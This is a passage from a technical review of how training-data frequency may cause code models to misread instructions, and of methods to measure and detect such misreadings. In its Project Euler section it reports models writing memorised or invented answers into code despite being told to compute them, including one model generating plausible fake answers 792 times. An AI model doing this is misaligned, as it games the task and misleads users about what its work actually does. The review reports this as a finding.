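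Given the plain request, the models evidently did not apply what they could state about the languages. They made a poor default choice, which is a real weakness, but they did not fail to follow an instruction. The experiment also recorded only which language they used, not whether the C++ programs worked.

### "Write a Java script"

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on programming problems in Python and Java. Some prompts asked for a "Python script" or a "Java script", and several models responded to the latter with JavaScript, a different language, which failed every test. The paper does not report how often this happened or which models did it.

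They present it as a failure to understand the prompt, but the phrase is ambiguous. "A Java script" literally means a script in Java. However, people often write "JavaScript" as two words, and programmers seldom call a Java program a script. The wording itself may therefore favour JavaScript, whatever the prior odds. The rest of the prompt only described the problem, so nothing else pointed to Java. A human programmer might reasonably have asked which language was meant. A request for "a Java program" would be a fairer test.

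The phrase could also distort comparisons between languages. Gao and colleagues report that almost all models scored 10 to 20 points higher in Python than in Java and attribute this to unbalanced training data. But their results show a gap of 10 points or more for only 6 of the 26 models, and four models did better in Java. Any JavaScript programs counted as failed Java programs would explain part of the gap.

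### Code in the wrong language

Moumoula and colleagues give a clearer case, in which a model misread which language to use. The prompt contained the start of a Java class, a comment asking for "a java function" that finds the last two digits of a factorial, and the function's first line in Java, but a compressed version of CodeLlama-13B answered in Python.

They measured how often this happens in ten models, mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024. The largest test of unambiguous requests had 22,080 prompts, each naming one of 12 languages. The share of programs in the requested language ranged from 93.07% for StarCoder2-15B to 99.99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. GPT-4.1-Mini reached 99.97%. When translating programs from one language to another, all ten models used the right language at least 98% of the time.

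The models made far more errors on another test, BabelCode. StarCoder2-15B wrote code in the right language 74% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 98%, with the other models in between. But Moumoula and colleagues call these prompts explicit in one place and say elsewhere that they lack explicit cues, so it is unclear how many of the errors are misreadings. The tools that identified the language were also wrong 1.8% of the time in a check, which could account for much of Qwen's 2% error rate.

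The programs in the wrong language mostly had valid syntax, and some passed tests. On BabelCode, the most common wrong language was Python for only five of the ten models, Java for four and JavaScript for one, although Moumoula and colleagues call Python a "universal attractor". Models often confused languages that look alike, writing Java when asked for C# or JavaScript when asked for TypeScript. This can fit the odds calculation, because a function's first line in C# looks much like Java and is therefore weak evidence for C#. Some of the switches from TypeScript to JavaScript may not be errors, since nearly all JavaScript is also valid TypeScript.

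The rate also depends on how a model is stored. Quantization reduces the numerical precision of a model's parameters so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The table gives the share of programs in the requested language on the 22,080 explicit prompts:

| Model | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 95.97% | 84.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.51% | 98.72% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.47% | 99.75% |
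| StarCoder2-15B | 93.07% | 68.93% |

In the two models with large drops, about 94% of the wrong programs were in Python. Quantization does not change a model's training data, so models with the same exposure to Python can have very different error rates. One explanation is that the loss of precision weakens the effect of the instruction more than it weakens the general preference for Python. Moumoula and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings or training data.

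A program in the right language can still misuse a function such as `split`, an error that Chen and colleagues trace to frequent patterns in training data. In Java, `split` treats its argument as a regular expression, so splitting "a,b;c" at `[,;]` gives three pieces. Python's string method `split` looks for the exact text `[,;]`, doesn't find it and returns the whole string as one piece.

### Named libraries and services

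Models from the same period could often follow an instruction to change libraries. *An Empirical Study of Python Library Migration Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well they replaced one library with another throughout existing code. GPT-4o made at least one correct change in 94% of the migrations and GPT-4o-mini in 93%. A Llama model did so in only 51%, partly because it had a lower limit on the length of its input and output. These figures include incomplete migrations, so they show only that the GPT models usually followed the request at least in part.

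The evidence on commercial services is less reassuring. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) includes two categories that concern technical choices: provider bias, where generated code systematically favours particular companies' services, and platform lock-in, where it steers users towards a single company's products. Both come from a 2025 study, *The Invisible Hand*. According to Basha and colleagues' summary of that study, models favoured providers such as Google and Amazon even when users had specified another service. Provider bias therefore covers both misreadings and default choices. The dataset that Basha and colleagues annotated extends one built to study social bias, so it is not suited to measuring how common either kind is.

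### Why old library calls persist

A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that other programs can call. When maintainers replace a function, they usually deprecate the old one first, meaning it still works but they advise against using it and plan to remove it. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has replaced its function for least-squares problems twice. Version 1.2 deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and version 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

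Code written before such a change stays online. Suppose programmers add 1,000 uses of a function to public code each year for five years, and the library then replaces it. In the following year, 800 new uses have the new call and 200 still have the old one. A corpus collected at the end of that year contains 5,200 old calls and 800 new ones, so the prior odds are 6.5 to 1 for the old call, even though most recent code uses the new one. Updates to existing code reduce the imbalance only slowly. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls. If programmers updated that share of the first 5,000 calls before the corpus was collected, the odds would still be about 2 to 1 for the old call.

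Wang and colleagues tested how often models write deprecated calls. They collected 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries and found real functions on GitHub that used one or the other. They cut each function off just before the call, which gave 28,125 prompts for the models to complete. All seven models, from the 350-million-parameter CodeGen to GPT-3.5, produced deprecated calls. Wang and colleagues blame old calls in the training data and the lack of information about deprecation when the model writes the code.

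Most of these models are now very old. Also, many of the deprecated calls were not misreadings. The prompts included 9,022 from functions that originally used the deprecated call, so the surrounding code may have been written for an old version of the library. Using the deprecated call was a reasonable default in those cases and may even have been necessary for the program to run.

Other prompts implied the right version. One function first checks that PyTorch is version 1.9.0 or later, then has to solve a least-squares problem. The old call, `torch.lstsq`, would still run on version 1.9.0 but would fail on any later version without it. The check is therefore a reason to use the new call, but a model can use this clue only if it has learned when the new call replaced the old one.

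Naming the new call in the prompt did not reliably remove that difficulty when Wang and colleagues tried it. After the model had written a deprecated call, they added a note about the replacement and had the model write the line again. When they instead put the new call into the output themselves and let the model fill in the rest, they corrected over 85% of the deprecated calls in every open model. Most of the open models were built to continue code and had little or no training in following instructions, so ignoring the note may not mean that they misread it.

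*CODEMENV* (2025) asks models to adapt code to a different version of its environment. On the easier Python problems, GPT-4o did best at updating old code, solving 43.84% on the first attempt and 59.59% within five attempts. If every problem had the same 43.84% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve 94% of them, so the model must have failed nearly every time on many problems. On the harder problems, which each contain several incompatible functions, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 7.32% on the first attempt.

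A strong preference for old calls would produce consistent failure, but so would a lack of information about the new ones. If a model's training data ends before a call is replaced, it does not include the new call, and stating the version number in the prompt does not supply it. Including the current documentation in the prompt would separate the two explanations, because a model that still wrote the old call could not be doing so for lack of information.

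## Testing whether training frequency is the cause

Frequency bias would make a model write a program that solves a more common task, but other causes can produce the same program. In the digits problem, the wrong program, which returned the largest element of the list, is more familiar than the right one, but it is also shorter and easier to write. Researchers have to rule out at least four other causes before blaming training frequency: missing information in the prompt, greater difficulty, unfamiliarity in general, and post-training. The rewording control in the code-rewriting study ruled out none of these, because it tested only whether new wording was enough to lower accuracy.

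### Missing information and other rival causes

If the prompt leaves out something the program needs, the model has to fill the gap, and the usual choice is then a sensible default, not a misreading. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had each taken one programming course. For each function, a student saw three to five tests and wrote a description. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 then wrote the function from the description and the function's first line, without the tests.

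Experts split each task into "clues", the pieces of information a prompt should contain. A function that totals a grocery bill had eight, including multiplying each price by its quantity and rounding to two decimal places. Students often forgot the rounding. Across 290 series of attempts, final prompts with every clue succeeded 90% of the time, and those missing at least one succeeded 29% of the time. The gap persisted when the researchers gave the same prompts to newer models:

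| Model | Solved with every clue | Solved with a clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

Poor terminology mattered much less. Replacing the students' unconventional terms with standard ones produced no reliable improvement.

The figures probably overstate the effect of missing clues. The experts chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, and students who remember every clue may also write more clearly. But the gap is large, so any study of misreading should first check that its prompts are complete.

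A few prompts failed with every clue present. One asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary and included the condition "if the key is a planet". The model wrote `if key in planets`, but `planets` was the function's parameter name for the dictionary, so the condition was always true. That line is very common in Python, which may have contributed to the error, but the parameter name is enough to explain it.

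Difficulty is harder to rule out as the cause, since common tasks are often easy. Jones and Steinhardt used it to explain Codex's file-deletion errors, in which they said the model replaced a hard condition with an easier one. A fair test needs to compare a common task with a rare one that is no harder, such as sorting in ascending order with sorting in descending order.

If a model handles rare tasks badly in general, it should fail in many ways, whereas frequency bias should produce one particular wrong program. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. PLSemanticsBench helps by comparing new symbols, which are only unfamiliar, with swapped operators, which already have a competing meaning. For models such as DS-Qwen 32B, the new symbols hurt performance much less than the swapped operators did.

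Post-training could also create a preference that the pretraining corpus doesn't explain, for example if annotators reward short programs. Comparing the same model before and after post-training can test for this. In the digits problem, Gemma-2-2B made the error before instruction training but not after, so post-training cannot have introduced it there, though this result covers only one task and one small model.

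### Counting patterns in open corpora

The most direct way to learn whether a task is common is to count how often it appears in the training data. This is impossible for most commercial models, because their developers do not publish that data, but a few models have open corpora.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that counts any exact string of tokens in trillions of tokens. It relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "find the max find the min", the order is:

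1. find the max find the min
2. find the min
3. max find the min
4. min
5. the max find the min
6. the min

All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list. "Find the" begins the first two entries, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the engine finds only the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion entries, about 40 halvings are enough. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The indexes cover four public corpora with about five trillion tokens in total.

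OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index to connect a model's output to its training data. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their data. The system finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of output, favoring longer stretches and those with rarer tokens. For each one it retrieves up to ten documents, then ranks the documents by relevance to the prompt and the answer. Tracing an output through the 4.6 trillion tokens of data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct takes about 4.5 seconds.

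OLMoTrace has three drawbacks for studying misreadings. It caps the number of documents it retrieves, so it shows that a line occurred in training but not how often. Its filter favours rare tokens, so it could drop a short, very common line such as `return max(digits)`. And a match can't continue past a line break, so the system can trace single lines of code but not a whole program. Its developers also warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an output.

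The bigger problem is that both tools match text, while the prior odds depend on how often each task appears. A search for `max(digits)` misses `max(nums)` and loops that track the largest value. A search for "largest number" misses "biggest element" but returns pages about population figures. To estimate the odds for the digits problem, a researcher would have to collect documents that pair a description with code, run the code, and count how many programs pick an element and how many join the digits. None of the studies of whole-problem misreadings described so far did this.

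Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied errors in ordinary text in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked an OLMo model questions with two conditions, one of which the model tended to ignore, and looked up how often each combination occurred in its training corpus. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. Affirmative mentions outnumbered negated ones by only 11,365 to 7,265, or about 1.6 to 1. That is a small imbalance to override an explicit "not", so the model's difficulty with negation may explain more of this error than frequency does. The paper gives five such examples and no comparison with questions the model answered correctly.

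Counts from training data don't show whether frequency changed anything inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula can turn the model's internal representation of the subject ("France") into its representation of the answer ("Paris"). To score a formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject and checked whether the model then gave the answer for a different subject.

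The score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together in training (r = 0.82) than with how often the subject (r = 0.66) or the answer (r = 0.59) occurred overall. High scores appeared once the subject-answer pairs in a relation had occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

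Pairs predict better than single terms, which is the important result for misreadings. This fits the latent key-task model, in which the prior depends on how often a task occurs with a particular cue. Merullo and colleagues also estimated from the representations how often an answer had occurred. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. For pairs, which a study of misreading would need, the estimates were barely better than guessing the average. The work covers facts, not code, and a correlation cannot establish that frequency produced the representations.

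### Comparing models and items by exposure

A stronger approach is to sort items by whether they appear in the model's training data and check whether its behaviour differs between the groups. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each paired with the programmer's later fix. The researchers searched for both versions in Stack-v2, a public code corpus used to train the StarCoder2 models. Their search tool, Data Portraits, stores a compressed record of 50-character pieces taken from the corpus at regular intervals. If a passage of at least 99 characters is in the corpus, it must contain at least one complete piece, so they padded shorter lines with the surrounding code.

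They then had each model continue the code five times from just before the changed line, and checked whether each continuation exactly matched the buggy or the fixed version. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the two versions. The table shows this comparison for StarCoder2-7B, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the probability of the least likely token.

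| Found in the corpus | Pairs | Fix preferred, by average | Fix preferred, by least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 57% | 76% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 44% | 78% |

When completing code, the models wrote the buggy line much more often than the fixed one in every group, including the group for which the corpus contained only the fix. The gap was larger when the corpus contained only the bug, but not much smaller when it contained only the fix. Exposure to the exact line therefore affects the output but does not explain why the models produced the bug more often overall.

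The average probabilities also move with exposure, from 62% in favour of the fix to 44%. The paper reports that another model, Mellum-4B, kept preferring the fix when measured by perplexity. But perplexity is the inverse of this average, so both must rank each pair the same way, and by the average Mellum-4B switched too, from 64% to 47%. The probability of the least likely token shows the opposite trend, with the strongest preference for the fix among pairs where the model had seen only the bug. Length may be responsible, because a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and the fix was more often the longer version in the group where only the fix was in the corpus.

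The preference for bugs in unseen code is not evidence against frequency, because a 99-character passage can be absent from the corpus while its pattern is common there. The dataset also includes only places where a programmer wrote the buggy version first, so it favors places where the bug is natural to write. The groups differ in more than exposure, too. Bugs that appeared in the corpus without their fix had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (recorded changes to a project), against 6,373 for those where only the fix appeared, so they may be more convincing. The prompt did not state what the line had to do, so a buggy completion was a bad default, not a misreading.

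*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the same function. The target model was trained on that function, and the reference model is a version of the same model from before that training. If only the target reproduces the function, difficulty cannot be the reason, because both models were given the same task.

They also replace text matching with running the code. Each model received the start of a function and continued it. A coding agent then wrote about ten inputs, ran the original function and both continuations, and compared what they did. A function counted as functionally memorised if three conditions held:

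1. The target's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. The reference's version did not.
3. The target's text differed substantially from the original.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the target reproduced a function's fixed values for particular cities in completely reorganised code. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Counting tasks in a corpus by exact matching would miss the same kind of repetition.

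Their analysis of duplicates is the closest thing to a measured link between task frequency and generated code. They counted near-copies of each Python function in the training data, separating copies with similar text from functions that were similar in meaning but differently written:

| What OLMo-3-32B produced | Near-copies in text | Similar in meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
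| Same behaviour, different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

The model reproduced behaviour most often when the corpus contained many differently written versions of the same logic, as expected if task frequency matters. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between models is imperfect, because the target model also trained on other data that may have made it better at programming. Their prompts did not describe the task, so reproducing the training function was not an error. The same method could test for misreading if the prompts described a variant of the function.

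In public problem collections, a problem's age gives a rougher measure of exposure, because people have discussed older problems online for longer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three low-cost models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) through two coding tools. The test used 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming exercises that each have one numerical answer. Adikari and Herath told the models to write code that computes each answer and not to insert known answers.

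The models often wrote a fixed number into the program anyway. For the first 100 problems, 44.3% of the numbers that could be compared with a published answer matched it. From problem 401 onwards, only 0.1% did. The models had evidently memorised many early answers and invented most of the later ones.

For both earlier and later problems, the models ignored the instruction and returned numbers they had not computed. Familiarity with a problem therefore determined whether the number was right, but not whether the model ignored the instruction. Workload seems to have mattered more. GPT-5.4 mini failed to attempt 87.0% of the problems when it had to put a hundred solutions in one file, and 41.8% when each solution had its own file. In the first case, it wrote a routine that turned the problem's number into a plausible-looking answer and used it 792 times, and none of those answers were correct.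 The evidence is limited because later problems are also harder and each configuration ran only once.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025) partly controls for difficulty. Across 1,191 LeetCode questions, GPT-4o did worse on newer ones even within the site's "medium" and "hard" levels. Newer questions could still be harder than older ones with the same label. The paper also does not report whether the failed programs solved older questions, so general unfamiliarity explains the result just as well as a preference for common tasks.

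They then replaced one keyword with a synonym in 750 questions that GPT-4o had solved, and accuracy fell to 93%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model whose output varies would fail a few of these questions if given the original wording again. If word frequency were the cause, rarer synonyms should have lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 92% with rarer synonyms and 95% with more common ones, too small a difference to rule out chance.

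### Setting the frequency by training

In all these comparisons, the researchers had no control over the models' training data. They can establish cause more firmly by choosing how often patterns appear in the data and then training models on it.

In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained existing models further on competing groups of invented facts with nearly the same wording. A common prompt might ask who is a renowned physicist, and a rare prompt might ask who is not, with a different name as the answer to each. The common group was 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as large as the rare one. The training data included both kinds of statement, so the model had been taught the right answer to each prompt.

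The researchers counted how often a rare prompt produced the common answer. They divided that rate by how often the model gave the same answer correctly to the common prompt, so that a model that had learned little would not appear free of the error. These are some of the resulting rates, in percent:

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
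| Llama-2-7B, negation | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-410M, time of an event | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M, random tokens | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

The measure counts only the common answer, so other wrong answers do not inflate it. The random-token task isolates the effect of frequency especially well because its sequences have no meaning and neither answer is inherently easier. This is the best evidence that an imbalance in training can by itself make a model give the common answer to a prompt that asks for the rare one.

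For negation, the rate is already 72.7% at 10:1 and rises only ten points by 100:1. Without a 1:1 condition, it is impossible to tell how much of the 72.7% comes from imbalance and how much from the difficulty of negation.

A later paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), trained models from scratch on artificial token sequences with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. It proposes that the error rate R grows with the logarithm of the ratio P:

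R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 50:1 to 100:1 raises it as much as going from 5:1 to 10:1. The paper gives formulas of the same form for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare case. When the researchers used the formulas to predict error rates for models trained further on other tasks, the predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%.

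The formula fits the earlier data less closely. For Llama-2-7B and the time of an event, a logarithmic line through the error rates at 10:1 and 100:1 would give 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, but the measured rates were 50.4% and 58.8%. The formula also can't hold at ever higher ratios, because the error rate has a ceiling, which Llama-2-7B reached on random tokens at 100:1.

None of these tasks involved writing code. The 2025 paper lists questions about time, location, gender, negation, mathematical and logical reasoning, and conflicts between an instruction and existing knowledge. The questions about conflicts are the closest to misreading an instruction. In one of them, the model is told to complete a proverb so that it ends in "thoughts", but the given opening is "Action speaks louder than", which is usually followed by "words".

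The law may not carry over to code unchanged. In most of these tasks, the model has to remember which arbitrary answer belongs to a prompt. But a programming specification contains enough information to work out the right program, even if the model has never seen it. The law also predicts more errors in larger models, while the code-rewriting study found that the accuracy drop shrank with size in the Qwen family. The formula for length is more promising because it predicts that one unusual requirement is easier to miss in a long, otherwise familiar prompt, which would fit the larger effects that several code studies found in longer tasks.

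*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) examines a task closer to code. It compares how often two small Spanish-language security models with different training mixes write well-formed tool calls, which are structured blocks of text that tell other software to run a command. About 65% of the smaller model's training text was code and technical material. The larger model trained mostly on web text but then had a dedicated phase of tool-use training. The models have 662 million and 1.1 billion parameters. On 269 examples from the tool-use data, the smaller model wrote well-formed calls 92.6% of the time and the larger one 10.0%.

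The smaller model also wrote calls when none was needed. When a prompt mentioned a shell command or a known security flaw but required only an ordinary answer, the model answered without a call only 9% of the time. It tended to use the frequent format even where it didn't belong, much as frequency bias would predict.

Going by a simple count of tool calls, however, the larger model should have won. The smaller model saw about 10 million tokens of instruction examples, while tool-use data made up 30% of the larger model's six-billion-token phase, or roughly 1.8 billion tokens. The order of training also seems to have mattered. Saved copies of the larger model show that it once gave tool calls a much higher probability but stopped doing so during the web-heavy phase. The share of code in the training data may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size, total training and schedule.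 Santillana calls the comparison a natural experiment and not an ablation, which would change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed.

### A decisive experiment

No study described here both sets the frequencies and measures misreadings in code. An experiment that did so could use pairs of rules like those of Liang and colleagues, such as returning the first or the last position of a list's maximum. It would need the following steps:

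1. Choose pairs of rules that take about equally long programs. Train a model on both in equal numbers and keep only pairs on which it does equally well.
2. Train otherwise identical models with ratios of 1:1, 10:1 and 100:1. Keep the rare rule at, say, 1,000 examples while the common one grows from 1,000 to 100,000, and use unrelated code to keep the total amount of training the same.
3. For each pair, train a second set of models with the roles reversed, so that the rare rule becomes the common one.
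4. Write new prompts that share the familiar wording but state the rare rule explicitly, and have people confirm that only one reading is possible.
5. Run every program on separating tests, which are inputs for which the two rules give different outputs. Record whether it follows the specified rule, the common rule or neither.

The training examples should also state the deciding phrase every time, and each phrase should occur with only one rule. The likelihood ratio then rules out the common reading whatever the prior odds, so a perfect predictor would make no errors whether the training ratio of common to rare examples was 1:1 or 100:1. If the share of programs that wrongly follow the common rule rises with the training ratio, the model is favouring the common rule more than the prompt supports, which is the definition of frequency bias.

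| Rival cause | How the design controls it | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Readers check every prompt | Readers disagree about the rule |
| Greater difficulty | The roles of the two rules are reversed | Errors stay with the same rule after the reversal |
| General unfamiliarity | The rare rule always has 1,000 examples | Most failing programs follow neither rule |
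| Post-training | Testing takes place before and after it | The preference appears only afterwards |

Examples of the two rules should be mixed evenly throughout training, since Santillana's saved models suggest that order can matter as much as quantity. Testing the model on a version of each prompt without the familiar phrase would show whether it can still apply the rare rule. The experiment needs many pairs, because repeated samples for one pair are not independent. If each ratio used different pairs, it would need about 140 pairs per ratio to detect a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of programs that follow the common rule, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

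Training small models would make this experiment affordable, but the results might not hold for much larger models trained on natural data. Researchers could check by taking an open model such as OLMo, running the code in its training corpus to count how often each task in a comparable pair occurs, and testing whether the ratios between those counts predict the model's misreadings. If frequency clearly affected the small models but the ratios in the natural corpus didn't predict misreadings, then frequency can cause misreading but probably isn't the main cause in practice.

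## Detecting a misreading in generated code

A program that solves the wrong task shows few signs of the mistake. It is a correct solution to a common exercise, so it compiles, runs without errors and looks familiar. Researchers can use corpus searches and code rewriting to study misreadings across many tasks, but a user has to judge a single program.

Error messages don't help detect a misreading. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 faulty samples that seven models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 stopped with an error while running. The researchers left out programs that ran but returned a wrong output, because judging an output requires knowing what the program should do. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of that size, but it excludes nearly every misreading.

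The excluded group may be large. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of easy and medium LeetCode problems in which 57% of the incorrect programs did not properly implement the task. Some of these must have used a bad method for the right task, so the figure does not measure how often models misread instructions.

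### Separating tests

A user can make a separating test, an input on which the specified and common readings give different outputs, in three steps:

1. Write down the specified task, then the most familiar task with similar wording.
2. Work out what each task should return for a few small inputs, until the two answers differ.
3. Run the program on that input and compare its output with both answers.

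Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings. A model could confuse the subsequence with the longest common substring, whose characters must be next to one another.

| Input strings | Longest common subsequence | Longest common substring | Separates the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ABCDE" and "ACE" | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| "ABXCD" and "ABCD" | 4 | 2 | Yes |
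| "ABC" and "ABC" | 3 | 3 | No |
| "ABC" and "XYZ" | 0 | 0 | No |

If the program returns 1 for the first pair, it probably looked for a substring. If it returns 2, it has some other bug. A faulty subsequence program could also return 1 by accident, so the second pair is worth running too.

Testing two identical strings or two unrelated strings can't distinguish the readings, though both are natural choices. Random inputs can also miss the difference. Of the 64 ordered pairs of three-letter strings made from A and B, the readings differ on only four, such as "AAA" and "ABA". *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) gives the general formula. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, m random tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. Here δ is 1/16, so three tests miss it 82% of the time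 and a hundred tests miss it 0.2% of the time. A single well-chosen test also reveals the difference, and it requires one expected output instead of a hundred.

Published benchmarks have the same weakness. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Austin and colleagues found that every program their best model wrote for it in 2021 deleted every occurrence but still passed all three tests, because no test string contained the character more than twice. For "hello" and the letter "l", both readings give "heo". The researchers added a test with "hellolloll", for which the right answer is "helollol" and deleting every "l" gives "heoo".

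Austin and colleagues then wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model's solutions to 33 of these problems passed the normal tests, but only 29 also passed the added tests, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. Because only four solutions failed, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%. The added tests also include edge cases such as an empty string, so the four failures may not be misreadings. They do not attribute the deletion error to training frequency. Frequency could be the cause, since Python programmers often delete every occurrence of a character with a single call to `replace`, but the model could also have produced that program because it is simpler.

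The main limitation of separating tests is that someone has to think of the wrong reading. This can be difficult for a user who has the right one in mind.

### Deleting the distinguishing phrase

A user can find the common reading by removing the words that rule it out from the prompt. In the digits problem, the user could delete "that can be formed" and ask for the program again. The new program probably follows the common reading. If the model writes the same program for both prompts, it probably ignored the phrase.

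In their 2024 paper on overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues automated this with token probabilities. They removed one token at a time from a prompt x to get a shorter prompt x′, then compared the probability of an output token y under the two prompts:

score = −log(0.5 + 0.5 × P(y | x′) / P(y | x))

Suppose a model writes "max" with probability 0.60 given the full prompt and 0.62 without the phrase. The probability barely changes, and the score is −0.02. A model that used the phrase might write "sorted" with probability 0.70 given the full prompt and 0.10 without it, for a score of 0.56. The formula as printed gives the higher score to the phrase that had an effect. The paper's text describes the opposite, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. The full method also sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty when some likely output tokens appear only with the full prompt, since such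 tokens suggest that the model used the removed words.

Zhang and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The scores ranged from 42.1% to 84.3%, depending on the model and task. Some of the models were wrong most of the time, and in those cases a detector can score well by flagging every answer. Llama-2-7B gave wrong answers to 82.7% of questions about celebrities, and the detector scored 73.8% for it. If the detector was tested on the same questions, flagging every answer would have scored 90.5%. The method did better where errors were rarer. Phi-2 was wrong on 43.2% of random token sequences, so flagging every answer would have scored 60.3%, and the detector scored between 64.4% and 84.3%.

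The researchers tested the method on factual questions, invented facts and random tokens, but not on code. For code, a more direct test would be to sample programs with and without the phrase and run them on the same inputs, since different tokens can begin the same algorithm. An unchanged program doesn't prove a misreading, because many phrases in a specification are redundant and a model can safely ignore them.

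### Comparing several sampled programs

If two programs return different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin and colleagues use this to detect errors without a reference solution. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs sampled for the same task disagree on a random input. Two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so

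P(two programs disagree) ≤ 2 × P(a program is wrong).

If programs that a model writes for the same task give different outputs for the same input, the model sometimes gets the task wrong. One study tested this check on 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. On average, disagreement revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of those in HumanEval.

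The method cannot detect an error that all ten programs share, and a strong frequency bias would produce such errors. In the worked example for the digits problem, all ten programs would follow the common reading 16% of the time at temperature 1 and 68% of the time at temperature 0.5. Measured detection also improves at higher temperatures. GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% at temperature 0.2 to 81% at temperature 1.

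Choosing the most common answer is riskier than looking for disagreement. *UCoder* (2025) relies on the assumption that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. A shared misreading breaks this assumption, because the wrong programs agree too.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's results suggest that this happens in practice. For each contest problem in LiveCodeBench, they sampled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. They ran all 100 on inputs written by GPT-4o and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. If the largest group's share of the samples was above a threshold, they returned a program from that group. Otherwise, they gave no answer. This reduced the error rate among returned answers from about 65% to 2%, and they still answered 36.8% of the problems that have a single correct output.

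Many of the remaining errors came from misunderstood prompts. On HumanEval, where only GPT-4o wrote the programs, four wrong answers had confidence above the threshold. The researchers traced all four to the prompt, and GPT-4o solved the problems with high confidence once they added a clarifying sentence to each. They call the original prompts ambiguous, so some of these errors may have been default choices. On LiveCodeBench, the programs in the largest group overlooked a constraint in 14 of 212 problems. Without those 14, the method could use a lower threshold and answer 54 problems without an error, up from 33. Removing another 17 problems, on which the largest group used an unsuitable algorithm, raised the number to 78. Confident errors therefore have other causes too, although the paper's abstract attributes them only to misread prompts.

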